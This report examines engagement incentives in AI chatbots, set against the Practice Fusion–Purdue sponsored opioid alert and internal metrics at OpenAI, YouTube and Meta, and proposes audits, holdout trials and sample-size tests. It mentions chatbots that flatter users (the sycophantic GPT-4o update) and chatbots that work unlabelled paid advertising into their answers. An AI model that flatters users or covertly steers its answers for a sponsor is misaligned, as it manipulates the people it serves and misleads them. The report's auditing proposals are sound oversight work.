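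The relationship-seeking versions made no measurable difference to emotional or social health. The estimated effect on emotional health was zero, plus or minus 0.05 standard deviations, so a large average effect over one month is very unlikely. However, people assigned to emotional topics ended slightly worse off (0.06 standard deviations) than people assigned to politics.

Attachment and appeal both peaked at a moderate setting, around λ = 0.5, and fell at the friendliest one. The typical model released in 2025 scored about 0.28. If companies select for appeal, they have reason to make chatbots somewhat friendlier than that, but only up to a point. The researchers also tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking had risen by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. Selection for engagement would produce such a rise, but companies might also have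 made chatbots friendlier because they thought users deserved a more pleasant assistant.

The trial did not test two parts of the argument. The researchers set the chatbot's friendliness themselves, so it did not result from an engagement target. Participants also followed a fixed timetable, so they couldn't gradually start using the chatbot for hours, which is how most of the alleged harm happened.

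### An experiment that would test the whole argument

No published study has measured the wellbeing of people who were free to use a chatbot as much as they liked and whose chatbot had been selected for engagement at random. That is the weakest point in the case. Companies run the first half of this experiment whenever they A/B test for retention. The full version would need three more things:

1. The company trains several versions of one model that differ only in the reward. One learns from expert ratings alone. A second also learns to raise the chance that the user returns the next week. A third learns instead from users' judgement, a month later, of whether the conversations had helped them. Protections for people in crisis stay the same in all three.
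2. Adults who have agreed to take part get one version at random and use it as they please for at least six months. Another group gets access only at the end, to show what would have happened without a chatbot.
3. Outside researchers survey everyone about sleep, money, time with other people and mental health, including those who stop using the product. They can end the trial early if one group does badly.

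The researchers would compare people by the version they received, because comparing them by hours of use would repeat the problem in the OpenAI and MIT trial.

The number of people needed depends on the size of the harm. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations in average wellbeing, at the usual level of significance, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

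Detecting an effect of d = 0.05 would take about 6,300 people in each group. Detecting a rare harm would take far more. If 1 percent of users would have a serious crisis anyway and the engagement-trained version raised this to 1.2 percent, each group would need about 43,000 people. Few universities could recruit that many, but Chai put at least 10,000 new users in each group just to measure retention.

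If the version trained for return visits got more use and left people worse off than the version trained on expert ratings, that would directly support the engagement argument, which now lacks such evidence. If it got more use and people did as well or better, OpenAI would have good reason to treat return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

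## Paid influence inside decision software

A company that wants customers to use its product more is serving its own interests. Software can also give worse advice because an outsider has paid for it, as happened in one opioid case. From July 2016 to spring 2019, Practice Fusion, a San Francisco maker of electronic health records, showed Purdue-funded alerts about pain to doctors as they used its software with patients.

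Practice Fusion gave doctors its software for free and earned money partly by creating alerts for drug companies. These alerts are a form of clinical decision support (CDS), in which software checks a patient's record against a rule and, if the record matches, suggests that the doctor consider a test, a question or a treatment. Sponsored alerts aren't always bad. In DocNotes' *When sponsored CDS is a crime* (2020), a former federal health technology official recalls that a sponsored vaccination reminder on the same system was based on evidence and got more patients immunised.

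The pain alert led to a criminal case. In January 2020, Practice Fusion accepted the Justice Department's *Statement of Facts* (2020) as true. The accompanying charge contains further details that the company did not admit. Both documents call the sponsor "Pharma Co. X". According to the Justice Department's *Purdue Pharma L.P. Pleads Guilty To Federal Felonies*, Purdue pleaded guilty in November 2020 to conspiring with Practice Fusion, and its chairman admitted in court that one purpose of the alert was to increase sales of Purdue's extended-release opioids.

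### Who proposed the alert, and what it was worth

Practice Fusion sought payment from Purdue. When talks began in autumn 2013, the two companies discussed using the software to screen patients for a history of substance abuse before long-term opioid treatment, but they dropped the idea. In March 2015 a Practice Fusion sales representative told colleagues that the average dose of Purdue's leading opioid was falling because doctors had become hesitant, which the representative attributed to "mostly political pressure". Eight days later, Practice Fusion presented slides at Purdue's headquarters for a pain alert based on the "brand objectives" of Purdue's three extended-release opioids, which included reaching patients who had never taken an opioid.

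A Practice Fusion account director then estimated what Purdue would gain. The April 2015 version of the model forecast 2,777 additional patients and between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in additional opioid revenue, a return of 5.8 to 7.8 times the cost. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's charge, Purdue expected 22,500 patients to switch to extended-release opioids but forecast a return of only 2 to 1, which it later cut to 1.31 to 1. Purdue's estimate had eight times as many patients and about a third of the return, so the companies were clearly using very different assumptions, and neither forecast deserves much trust. Both companies, however, valued the alert by the opioid sales they expected it to produce.

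Practice Fusion admits that it knew it was unlawful to sell alerts on this basis. The account director, the only employee to earn a commission on the deal, wrote "Don't include the ROI [return on investment] in the proposal" and planned to take Purdue through the figures in person. Another executive wrote that the goal was "to sell it as a study" while getting marketing money to pay for it.

The contract took effect on 1 March 2016. Purdue agreed to pay $959,700, with $144,600 for an analysis of past patient data and the rest for the alert. Under the contract, the project would follow national guidelines and would not encourage the use of any Purdue product. In its notes from the first design call, Practice Fusion defined success as more prescriptions for Purdue's medicines, "APPROPRIATELY".

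### How marketing staff shaped it

Purdue's director of online marketing, who was not a doctor, reviewed drafts of the alert and in January 2016 asked for a checkbox for doctors to record that they had started a patient on an extended-release opioid. The director thought this would prompt doctors to reassess the patient's treatment later. Practice Fusion's account director, also not a doctor, sent back a draft that listed these opioids as a treatment option. Practice Fusion's chief medical officer approved the change despite having no experience treating pain or prescribing these drugs.

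Purdue's marketers also chose the Brief Pain Inventory, a questionnaire about how severe a patient's pain is and how it affects daily life. A doctor employed by Purdue warned in April 2016 that the questionnaire could increase the use of extended-release opioids, and that the programme "can not look as if we are causing a change in Rx" (prescriptions). In June the same doctor got the plan changed. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's charge against Purdue, the companies would no longer measure switches to extended-release opioids or the increase in Purdue's prescriptions. The alert stayed the same, so the doctor's objection left the problem in place and removed the measurement that could have exposed it.

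### What doctors saw

The finished product had three alerts. One prompted the doctor to record a pain score from 0 to 10. Another suggested the questionnaire if the patient had scored 4 or more at least twice in three months or had a diagnosis of chronic pain. The last prompted the doctor for a follow-up plan and offered a menu of treatments. The menu named no brands and included physical therapy, non-opioid painkillers, surgery, referral to a specialist and "Opioid Therapy (short-acting, long-acting/extended release)".

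Two weeks after the contract took effect, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, published a guideline on opioids for chronic pain. Staff at both companies read it while they were designing the alert. The menu departed from it, and from the federal quality measure that the contract cited:

| Official guidance | What the alert did |
|---|---|
| Prefer treatments other than opioids (CDC) | Listed opioids on an equal footing with the alternatives |
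| Start with immediate-release opioids (CDC) | Offered both kinds together, even for patients new to opioids |
| Keep extended-release opioids for severe, continuous pain, after at least a week of daily immediate-release opioids (CDC) | Offered them for milder pain and for separate bouts of short-term pain |
| Record a plan whenever an assessment finds pain (quality measure) | Asked for a plan only if pain was chronic or scores were repeatedly high |

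The companies took most of the treatment list from a medical journal article about opioid abuse and added opioids to the list. They left out the article's advice on preventing abuse, such as screening patients for addiction and checking the state's prescription database.

The alert influenced doctors before they chose a treatment, by repeatedly making pain the subject of the appointment. It looks milder than a sales visit because doctors could still choose physical therapy from the menu. According to Practice Fusion's emails, Purdue had 83 percent of the market for branded extended-release opioids, so almost any growth in that market would benefit the company, even without its name on the screen.

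### How often it appeared and what it did

By the end of November 2016 the alert had appeared during 21 million visits, to 97,000 health care providers treating 7.5 million patients. The total passed 230 million before Practice Fusion removed the alert. At a meeting in December 2016 Practice Fusion told Purdue that prescribing had generally shifted towards extended-release opioids, and that only 39 percent of patients on these drugs had less pain afterwards, the lowest figure for any treatment it compared. Those patients may have been the hardest to treat, so the figure doesn't show that the drugs worked worst, but it gave Purdue no medical reason to want more prescriptions. A Purdue lawyer at the meeting considered pausing the programme because it had not gone through proper legal review. Practice Fusion then supplied papers for the review, but did not explain the alert's commercial purpose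 in them.

The companies later presented a poster at a public symposium, reporting that the share of care plans mentioning opioids had fallen from 33.1 to 20.2 percent. But the alert also greatly increased the number of care plans. If the total rose by more than 64 percent, the number mentioning opioids rose too. The poster did not report actual prescriptions of extended-release opioids or disclose that Purdue's marketing budgets had paid for the alert.

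Practice Fusion admitted that providers who received the alert prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who didn't. This comparison can't show that the alert caused the difference, because the alert appeared for patients in pain. Prosecutors also alleged that the alert produced tens of thousands of extra prescriptions, but Practice Fusion did not admit this. Under the Justice Department's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2020), the company would have to admit it only if it broke the agreement and failed to fix the breach.

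*The Impact of Manipulated CDS Algorithm on Opioid Prescribing Decision* (Li and Zhou, 2025) provides better evidence. The study used Medicare records and a difference-in-differences design to compare 5,401 doctors who had adopted Practice Fusion's software before the alert existed with other doctors in the same areas and specialties. Before the alert, Practice Fusion's users prescribed slightly fewer long-acting opioids than the others. While the alert was running, they prescribed 5.9 percent more than the comparison predicted, or about 0.8 extra prescription claims per doctor per year. That is roughly 13,000 extra claims over three years for this group alone, so the government's figure of tens of thousands across all users is plausible. Prescribing was falling in both groups, and the alert appears to have slowed the decline among Practice Fusion's users.

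In 2019–2021, when the alert was gone for all or most of the period, the estimated difference grew to 11.6 percent. Li and Zhou attribute this to habit. The other doctors may instead have been cutting back faster for unrelated reasons. However, the two groups had followed similar trends before the alert, and the result held for doctors who had moved to a new location or employer and so had new patients. If habit is the explanation, removing a biased recommendation doesn't fully undo its effect on the people who relied on it.

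### Why the sponsorship was hard to see

The alert looked like any other clinical reminder, and Practice Fusion's account director called it a "non branded effort" in an internal email. In April 2014 an employee warned a colleague that letting a sponsor influence clinical decisions had "legal implications" that a marketing programme displaying a banner did not. Doctors know that a banner is an advertisement, but they had reason to assume the alert reflected medical evidence.

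Federal rules, which the official behind DocNotes had helped write, already required certified software to let users look up who had funded an alert's development. Practice Fusion did this for at least one alert, about Gaucher disease, which listed the drug company Genzyme as its funder. The official did not know whether it had done so for every alert. Patients didn't see the pain alert. Even if it listed Purdue somewhere, a busy doctor would have had to look for the name, which would not have revealed that marketers had edited the menu.

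No authority checked such tools before release or routinely afterwards, according to a medical journal commentary described by Managed Healthcare Executive. Prosecutors had to find the evidence themselves. Practice Fusion told them several times that it had found nothing troubling. It began to cooperate only after they said in spring 2019 that they were ready to bring charges, and it then removed all its sponsored alerts.

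Practice Fusion paid $145 million, about 150 times what it had received from Purdue. The total included a $25.4 million fine, forfeiture of the $959,700 from Purdue, and $118.6 million to settle civil claims. Prosecutors agreed to drop the charges after three years if the company kept to the agreement, which also required outside review of sponsored alerts. EHRIntelligence reported that the government later accused the company of violating the agreement, and that the company settled the dispute with a $200,000 fine and an eleven-week extension.

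### Advertising in AI assistants

A sponsor could buy a labelled advertisement beside a chatbot's answer, as on a search page. It could pay for a suggested question, which would steer the conversation much as the pain alert steered an appointment. Or it could pay to change the answer itself, through the model's training, its standing instructions or the documents it searches. A paid change to the answer would be harder to notice than Practice Fusion's menu, because a chatbot words each answer differently, so two users comparing screens would expect differences.

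Most of the advertising that AI companies have announced is labelled. In January 2026, OpenAI promised that advertisements in ChatGPT would be labelled and kept separate from answers, that they would not influence those answers, and that advertisers would not see users' conversations. It also said it would keep advertisements away from users it believed to be under 18 and from conversations about health, mental health or politics. It began testing them in the United States the next month, for users of the free version and the cheapest subscription. Anthropic said that February that Claude would carry no advertising, partly because advertising would give the company a reason to maximise how long people stayed and how often they returned. Perplexity, an AI search company, had begun testing sponsored follow-up questions in 2024, which advertisers paid for and Perplexity's own system answered.

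OpenAI excludes health, the subject on which drug companies most want to reach doctors, but other companies sell them that access. OpenEvidence, a chatbot that answers clinical questions from medical research, is free to verified US health professionals and earns its money from advertising, much of it by drug companies. It says it keeps advertisements separate from its answers. Doximity, a professional network for doctors that also offers AI tools, earns most of its revenue from drug companies and health systems. This combination of free software and drug company money resembles Practice Fusion's business. The resemblance is not evidence that either company has sold influence over an answer, and an openly labelled advertisement is much closer to the banner that Practice Fusion decided against. But if one extra patient is worth $3,000 or more to a drug company, it can afford to pay a lot for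 a small change in what doctors read.

The promises to keep advertising separate are useful because they are specific enough to test. On their own, they are weak evidence that it will stay separate, since Practice Fusion's contract made a similar promise.

### Whether users notice

In a 2024 study, Brian Tang and colleagues at the University of Michigan built a chatbot that worked personalised product advertisements into its answers. They tested three versions with 179 participants: one without advertisements, one with unlabelled advertisements and one with labelled ones. Participants had trouble spotting the advertisements and rated the unlabelled version's answers more highly. Once they learned about the advertising, they found it manipulative and intrusive. A company that judged the versions by user ratings could therefore have released the one with hidden advertisements.

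The study was small, and its participants were not doctors choosing a treatment. Even so, doctors' expertise may protect them less than one would hope. Li and Zhou found that doctors rarely changed record systems. In any year, they had about a 0.3 percent chance of moving to a product other than Practice Fusion's, so few could have punished a vendor by leaving, even if they had suspected something. The long-term effect on prescribing was smaller in states where the 2020 settlement attracted more public attention. Those states may also have been doing more about opioids in other ways, but the finding suggests that doctors can correct for an influence once they know about it.

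### Separating a sponsor's influence from the company's own interest

A sponsor's payment leaves evidence. In Practice Fusion's case, there was a contract, a price, a sales forecast and a marketing budget that funded the payment. An investigator who had asked for every payment connected with an alert would have found Purdue's quickly. When a chatbot company trains its model to bring users back, no outside party pays or is paid, so a register of sponsors would show nothing unusual. The kickback law used against Practice Fusion applies because federal health programmes paid for some of the opioids. It doesn't cover a company's efforts to make its own product more popular.

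An auditor could test for a sponsor's influence from outside by switching a campaign on and off at random and asking the chatbot the same questions in both conditions. If a treatment appears in 20 percent of answers without the campaign and 22 percent with it, about 6,500 answers in each condition would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A program could collect that many in a day. The auditor should count whole classes of treatment as well as brand names, because a search for "OxyContin" would have found nothing in Practice Fusion's menu. The auditor should also check which questions the chatbot raises unprompted.

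This test would miss engagement-driven design, because a chatbot trained to keep people talking would behave the same way whether or not a campaign was running. An auditor would have to compare versions of the model trained for different goals to detect it, and that requires the company's cooperation.

Advertising revenue tends to rise with use, so selling advertisements gives the company more reason to increase use, even if no sponsor influences an answer. OpenAI said in its January 2026 announcement that it does not optimise ChatGPT for time spent. Even if every answer were independent of sponsors, that would not show whether OpenAI's statement is true.

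## Internal measurements that would reveal the pressure

OpenAI could show whether it optimises ChatGPT for time spent by producing its teams' targets, test results and bonus rules. Any of these can be an internal signal, meaning a measurement, target, pay rule or recorded objection inside a company that shows pressure towards harmful use. Pay rules are the simplest to interpret, because a chatbot company's bonus plan would show directly whether it pays staff for retaining users. *Designing Technology Remedies* (Chapman, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports that settlements with four opioid makers ended volume-based pay. The other signals take some calculation, and all of them can mislead.

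### What OpenAI counts

OpenAI already estimates how many people show signs of serious distress or attachment in their conversations. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gives the percentages below. The last column applies them to 800 million weekly users, the round figure in Dataconomy's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025).

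| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Possible emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap because one person can show several signs. People also become suicidal for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT, so the table counts users in apparent distress, not users whom ChatGPT harmed. The figures would be better evidence of harm if OpenAI compared them between versions of the product.

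Rare events are also hard to count. Suppose 1 user in 1,000 is at risk, and a detection system catches 80 percent of these users but wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 other users. More than half of its flags will be false alarms. OpenAI acknowledged this problem and warned that later figures might not be comparable because it expected to keep refining its definitions and methods.

OpenAI also said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for new models. Those tests measure how well a model replies to people in difficulty. OpenAI estimated that its latest update had cut the share of replies that fell short of its standards by 65 to 80 percent. That is a real improvement if the estimate is right. But a chatbot could reply better to each dependent user while other features of the product made more users dependent, and only tracking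 the share of users who are dependent would reveal that.

### Habitual use at YouTube and Meta

Social media companies have measured heavy use for longer, and a federal lawsuit by school districts has made some of their figures public. Chapman and colleagues cite a 2018 YouTube goal of increasing the number of habitual users. That year, YouTube's digital wellbeing staff estimated that about 10 percent of its users aged 13 to 24, or 32 million people, habitually watched for more than two hours a day. About 7 percent of teenagers on YouTube watched past midnight on school nights. Both estimates appear in *YouTube* (2026), the campaign group Tech Oversight's digest of unsealed documents from the case.

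"Habitual" may mean different things in the goal and in the estimate. A growth team might use the word for anyone who opens the app on most days, including someone who watches one cooking video. But in a 2019 strategy paper, YouTube staff wrote that driving more frequent daily use was "not well aligned with our efforts to improve digital wellbeing". At the Los Angeles trial in 2026, Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube vice president, defended an older goal of a billion hours of viewing a day. He said the aim was to give people value and that YouTube "is not designed to maximize time", according to Dawn.

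The school districts quote similar material from Meta in *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), though their lawyers chose the passages to help their case. In one document, Meta expected its work in high schools to bring in 5 percent more daily teenage users over 18 months, but only 2.5 percent more monthly ones. The daily figure can grow faster only if the average teenage user comes back more often, so the plan relied on more frequent use as well as more users. In a discussion that began in December 2020, a Meta data scientist who had taught a university course on addiction worried that targets for sessions, or visits to the app, gave Meta a reason to make its products "more addictive, without providing much more value".

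### Growth targets that count harmful use

Purdue tried to win back OxyContin sales in 2013, although its own study had linked some of those sales to abuse. A chatbot company does something similar if it sets a growth target that counts all use, including use by people its safety team has flagged.

An investigator can check whether a product team would have met its target without the flagged users. Suppose a companion app's team has to raise conversation time by 5 percent, and it goes from 1,000,000 hours a month to 1,050,000. Users flagged at any point in the period account for 40,000 of the hours at the start and 70,000 at the end, so they supplied 30,000 of the 50,000 extra hours, or 60 percent. Everyone else's time rose by about 2 percent, which would have missed the target.

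Losing heavy users affects a target for the number of users less than a target for time spent, because heavy users supply so much of the time. If everyone whom OpenAI counts as possibly reliant on ChatGPT left, the number of weekly users would fall by only 0.15 percent. At two hours each, YouTube's 32 million young heavy viewers would account for 64 million hours a day, or about 6 percent of the billion-hour goal, which is enough to determine whether a team meets its target for the year.

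This calculation misses harmed users whom nobody flagged, and it treats all of a flagged person's time as harmful even if they spent most of it on homework. The written target may also leave out what managers care about. In 2019 emails that the Justice Department later published (Google, 2023), an employee reported that a colleague had asked for growth in search queries to be removed from the company's written goals. She feared that leaks would raise investors' expectations. An investigator should therefore ask which numbers managers discussed each week, as well as which were written goals.

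A company can also look for a better target. Fortune (2019) reported that YouTube had introduced a measure called "quality watch time", intended to identify videos that did more than keep people on their phones. YouTube was still deciding how the measure would work.

### How much comes from the heaviest users

According to Purdue's 2013 marketing plan, 1.5 percent of prescribers wrote about 30 percent of the prescriptions. A chatbot company can calculate what share of total time or messages comes from the most active tenth of its users, and what share of revenue those same users bring in.

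Comparing the top tenth of users' share of hours with their share of revenue is more informative than looking at either share alone. If they account for 60 percent of the hours but 12 percent of the revenue, as might happen with a flat subscription, the company has a reason to discourage their heaviest use. If they also account for 60 percent of the revenue, through advertisements or paid extras, the company would lose a lot by helping them cut back.

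A high concentration of use isn't evidence of harm, since the heaviest users of a general assistant may be programmers at work. Ranking people by a single week also picks out those who happened to have a deadline. The company can avoid this by ranking users in one month and measuring their use in the next.

The top tenth of users can be too broad a group. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025), a set of proposals for regulating social media feeds, suggests calculating some measures for the top 1 percent as well. According to the school districts' brief, one Meta document reported that more than 550,000 American teenagers spent 28 hours a week on Instagram, which an average across all users would not have shown.

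### Signs of harm among light and heavy users

Purdue could spot suspicious doctors by comparing how far their prescriptions fell after it made OxyContin harder to crush. A chatbot company can make a similar comparison by sorting its users into ten equal groups by how much they use the product, then calculating the share of each group flagged for warning signs. OpenAI's October figures cover all weekly users together, so they don't show whether the signs are more common among people who use ChatGPT for hours a day. Meta found that as the number of sessions rose, more people reported sleep problems or felt that they spent a lot of time on Facebook.

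Chatbot companies could easily get this calculation wrong, because someone who sends more messages gives the detection system more chances to make a mistake. If the system wrongly flags a fraction f of harmless messages, the chance that a user with m harmless messages gets at least one false flag is

1 − (1 − f)^m

If a company wrongly flags one in 100,000 messages as a sign of trouble, a person who sends 10 messages has a 0.01 percent chance of a false flag, and a person who sends 1,000 has a 1 percent chance. The heavy user is a hundred times more likely to be flagged even when neither person is troubled. To prevent this, the company can check the same number of messages from each user or survey users directly.

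An accurate pattern doesn't show what caused it, but the company can use it to decide what to investigate. If signs of emotional reliance were ten times as common in the top group as in the middle one, a team planning to move people from the middle to the top would need a good reason to think those people wouldn't start showing more of these signs.

### Launches that went ahead over an objection

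Purdue's managers kept doctors who had been reported on the lists for sales visits, even after a sales manager objected. The clearest counterpart in the AI industry is OpenAI's release of the sycophantic GPT-4o update after some testers said it felt off. One such case could be bad luck, so a company looking for a pattern can count how many launches drew a written safety objection and how many of those it changed or stopped. It can then check how harm indicators moved after the launches that went ahead unchanged.

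Suppose staff objected to 20 of a company's 200 launches, and the company released 15 of those 20 unchanged. Suppose also that harm indicators rose after 6 of those 15 launches (40 percent), but after only 9 of the 180 that drew no objection (5 percent). The objectors evidently had some insight into which launches were riskier, and the company would have been wise to listen to them more often.

Meta launched more than 100 changes to Reels, Instagram's short videos, in the first half of 2021. It recorded that 17 of them led to "integrity regressions", meaning that measures of safety got worse. A former employee testified that Meta did not test how the changes affected one another. Meta's figures don't show how many of the 17 changes anyone had warned about beforehand.

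The number of objections is a poor measure by itself. Staff object more when they expect managers to listen, so a company with no objections may have frightened or indifferent staff. Some objections will also be wrong, and records of them may be missing. A senior YouTube executive testified that his team kept its chat history switched off because junior staff went back through old messages and took things out of context. That reason is plausible, but switching off the history also removes the informal warnings that an investigator would most want to read.

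The same count should include safety features that a company never launched. In February 2018, slides on YouTube's autoplay feature concluded that switching it off or limiting it at night could help people sleep, according to an earlier digest by Tech Oversight (2026). A 2021 planning document shows that staff had considered helping users with late-night viewing but found that other projects offered a higher return on investment. Every company has to choose between projects, but if safety features keep losing because staff judge them by the same measure of return as growth features, the company in effect decided the outcome when it chose the measure.

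### New names for warning signs

Mallinckrodt labelled flagged orders "peculiar" because calling them "suspicious" would have required a report to the authorities. According to the school districts' brief, Meta's researchers discussed what to call compulsive use of Instagram. One asked, "Do we want to call it addiction?" and the reply was "we would never want to say that!" Meta's usual term was "problematic use".

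That exchange looks bad, but researchers also dispute the word "addiction," and Meta defined its own term, "problematic use." People met the definition if they felt guilty about using Facebook or unable to control it, and if it harmed their sleep, parenting, relationships or productivity, both very often or all the time. A 2019 survey of 42,000 people in several countries found that 12.5 percent met this standard. In 2018, with different questions and only American users, Meta had classed 3.1 percent as severe and another 55 percent as mild. It then published research that gave 3.1 percent as an upper bound. The published and internal research both used the term "problematic use," but someone who had read only the published figure would have been badly misled.

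When a chatbot company replaces "dependence" with "high engagement", or narrows its definition of emotional reliance, how many conversations it flags matters more than what it calls them. The company can apply the old and new definitions to the same conversations. If the old one flags 1,000 and the new one flags 600 of those, an outsider can read a random sample of the 400 that dropped out. These may be false alarms that the company was right to remove. The outsider should also check whether the old label triggered some action, such as a review or a limit on notifications, that the new one doesn't.

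Blunt language can also mislead. Tech Oversight's digest prominently quotes a Google employee's line that the "goal is not viewership, it's viewer addiction". The line comes from 2012 notes on an app for video creators. One remark about one app is much weaker evidence about YouTube than a definition that staff used in surveys for years.

### Research that stopped after bad results

Purdue and Practice Fusion dropped their plan to measure switches to stronger opioids after a doctor at Purdue warned that it would look bad. In late 2019, Meta designed a larger study, later called Project Mercury, that would ask randomly chosen people to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month. In pilot tests, people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta then halted the project, saying that negative media coverage of the company had biased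 the participants' answers.

Meta's reason has some merit, because people know when they have given up Facebook, and those who have read that it is bad for them may expect to feel better. But Meta could have tested this explanation, for instance by asking people beforehand what they expected. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive, asked whether the company could attribute the whole effect to media coverage. Another employee warned that if the results were bad and leaked, Meta would look like the tobacco companies.

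A chatbot company can register each study of harm when it begins, with a planned end date, and later compare completion rates for studies with reassuring and worrying early results. If it finishes nine of ten reassuring studies but only four of ten worrying ones, it is probably stopping research because of the findings. A trial that is hurting its participants should still end early, and the question is then whether the company changes the product.

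An empty register of stopped studies is harder to interpret. Chapman and colleagues write that companies are cutting research into harm because plaintiffs use it as evidence against them. A company that never started a study would have nothing to list, so it would look better than Meta by this measure.

### How large a test has to be

Companies often defend themselves by saying that they didn't know. Whether they could have known depends partly on how many users they have. Suppose a chatbot company tests a new memory feature for a week. Retention rises by 2 percent, from 40.0 to 40.8 percent of users. The share of users who show signs of emotional reliance rises from 0.15 to 0.20 percent, and average satisfaction hardly moves. The number of users the company needs in each group to detect the rise in emotional reliance is roughly

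n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

- p is the mean of the two rates, 0.175 percent, or 0.00175.
- p(1 − p) is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, which measures how much it differs from person to person.
- d is the difference to detect, 0.05 percentage points, or 0.0005. Because the formula squares it, halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of users.
- 16 is a rounded value of 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². The 2 is there because chance affects both groups. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent when there is no real difference, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of size d.

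The company would need about 112,000 users per group. It would expect to flag about 168 users in the old-version group and 224 in the new-version group.

By the same formula, the company needs only about 60,000 users per group to detect the gain in retention. A test of that size would have only a slightly better than even chance of detecting the rise in emotional reliance. A team that planned the test around retention could honestly report a success and no significant sign of harm.

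Measuring average satisfaction would not help. Suppose each additional person with signs of reliance became 3 points less satisfied on a 10-point scale. These people are only 0.05 percent of users, so the average would fall by 0.0015 points. If satisfaction has a standard deviation of 2 points, the company would need about 28 million users per group to detect the drop.

Two test groups of 112,000 would together include about one in 3,600 of ChatGPT's weekly users. A rise of 0.05 percentage points across all 800 million would mean 400,000 more people showing the signs each week. OpenAI has enough users for the test and, since October 2025 at the latest, has had a way to count the signs. If it missed a change of this size now, the most likely explanations would be that it hadn't checked the count in its tests or had made the tests too small. A companion app with only 200,000 users could not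 run this test and would have to rely on surveys, interviews or a closer study of its heaviest users.

An imperfect detection system increases the number of users needed. If it catches only half of the real cases and the rest of its flags are false alarms, a true rise from 0.15 to 0.20 percent might appear as a rise from 0.15 to 0.175 percent. OpenAI would then need about 415,000 users per group, which it could still easily get.

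A significant result could also be a false alarm. A company that runs 1,000 harmless tests a year will get about 25 false alarms in the harmful direction, so it should repeat a worrying test before drawing conclusions. Or the feature may have retained distressed people who would otherwise have left, without making anyone worse. A general increase in users wouldn't explain much, since 2 percent more users would raise the indicator only from 0.150 to 0.153 percent. But if the feature was especially likely to retain distressed people, the company would need to survey everyone in the test, including those who had left, to learn whether staying had done harm.

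### Year-long holdout experiments

Small changes can add up to a harm that no single test detects. If ten launches each raised the indicator by 0.005 percentage points, the company would need nearly 10 million users per group to detect any one increase. Together, the launches would produce the 0.05-point rise in the example above, which the company could detect with 112,000 users per group.

A holdout experiment measures the combined effect by keeping a random group of users off product changes for a long time. Many companies already run them for their own purposes, and Meta and Twitter have published results from holdouts that withheld advertisements and personalised feeds for years. The Knight-Georgetown Institute proposes that social media companies should have to run them continuously, as follows:

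1. Each year the company chooses a new group that matches its users in age, region and amount of use. It includes extra people from groups at higher risk, such as minors and the top 1 or 0.1 percent of users by activity.
2. For at least 12 months these people keep the product as it was at the start. The only changes they receive are ones meant to prevent direct and immediate harm, such as a reduction in suicidal thoughts, without raising engagement or revenue.
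3. The company compares them with everyone else on retention after 1, 6 and 12 months, on surveys of good and bad experiences, and on measures of wellbeing or conflict.
4. It publishes the combined results without identifying anyone.

A year matters because some changes look bad at first and good later. A feature that helps people finish sooner may reduce daily minutes in the first month but leave users more satisfied by the twelfth, and companies that judge by short tests would drop it.

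Chapman and colleagues recommend the same experiments for chatbots, where they would be harder to run. A company can easily keep a feed's old ranking rules for a year, but a chatbot company would have to keep an old model running while its competitors released several better ones. People in the holdout group would hear about the new model and might leave for something similar. The new model would also be more accurate, so it could do better on average even if its friendlier manner had made a few people dependent. A second holdout group could get each new model but keep the old settings for memory, notifications and follow-up questions, which would help separate the effect of better answers from the effect of features that bring people back. The company should also identify its heaviest users before the experiment starts, because the changes themselves may affect who becomes a heavy user.

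A company can get a flattering result by neglecting the holdout group. If engineers stop maintaining the systems behind the old version, the holdout users get a worse product each month and the current version looks better by comparison. The Knight-Georgetown Institute therefore wants an independent auditor to examine both versions and the make-up of the holdout group every year.

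## Audits and independent monitors

Purdue pleaded guilty in May 2007 and had an outside reviewer for five years afterward. In 2020 it admitted to a conspiracy that ran from May 2007 to March 2017, so it was committing crimes the whole time the reviewer was in place. An outside audit of a chatbot company could fail in the same way if the auditor looks at the wrong records.

### What Purdue agreed to in 2007

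A corporate integrity agreement is a contract in which a health care company accepts government supervision as part of settling a case. The Department of Health and Human Services' Office of Inspector General negotiates and enforces these agreements, which it says typically last five years.

The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Corporate Integrity Agreement* with Purdue required the company to keep a compliance officer who reported to the board at least every quarter and did not answer to the general counsel or chief financial officer. Employees received at least two hours of training in the first year, and those involved in selling or marketing received three more. Purdue also had to run a hotline for complaints and report probable violations of health care or drug marketing law within 30 days of concluding that one had occurred. Its written policies had to ensure that pay did not "inappropriately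 motivate" staff to sell improperly.

Purdue hired the outside reviewer itself, from among accounting, auditing or consulting firms. The inspector general's office could reject the firm or later require a new one. The reviewer had two jobs:

- In the second and fourth years it examined Purdue's policies in nine areas, including promotional material, discipline and pay.
- Every year it checked two samples of records. One contained 75 questions that doctors had put to Purdue's medical staff through, or after contact with, a sales representative. The other contained 50 forms on which sales managers had recorded what representatives told doctors.

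The managers filled in these forms while accompanying each representative for at least five days a year. A representative who wanted to mislead a doctor could wait for a day when the manager was not there.

A less obvious weakness of the samples was that 80 of the 125 records concerned possible problems Purdue had already noticed. Forty of the 75 questions had to be ones that Purdue's compliance officer had already marked as suspect, and 40 of the 50 forms had to come from employees the officer had already investigated. The reviewer could tell whether Purdue had handled these properly, but was unlikely to find anything that Purdue had missed or preferred to ignore.

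### What the reviewer missed

The nine areas included neither the lists of doctors whom representatives visited nor the programme through which staff reported doctors who seemed to be supplying the illegal market. A representative could therefore visit the Nevada doctor known as "Candyman", describe OxyContin accurately and receive a perfect review. The reviewer could have seen the problem only by comparing the complaints about doctors with the record of visits to them.

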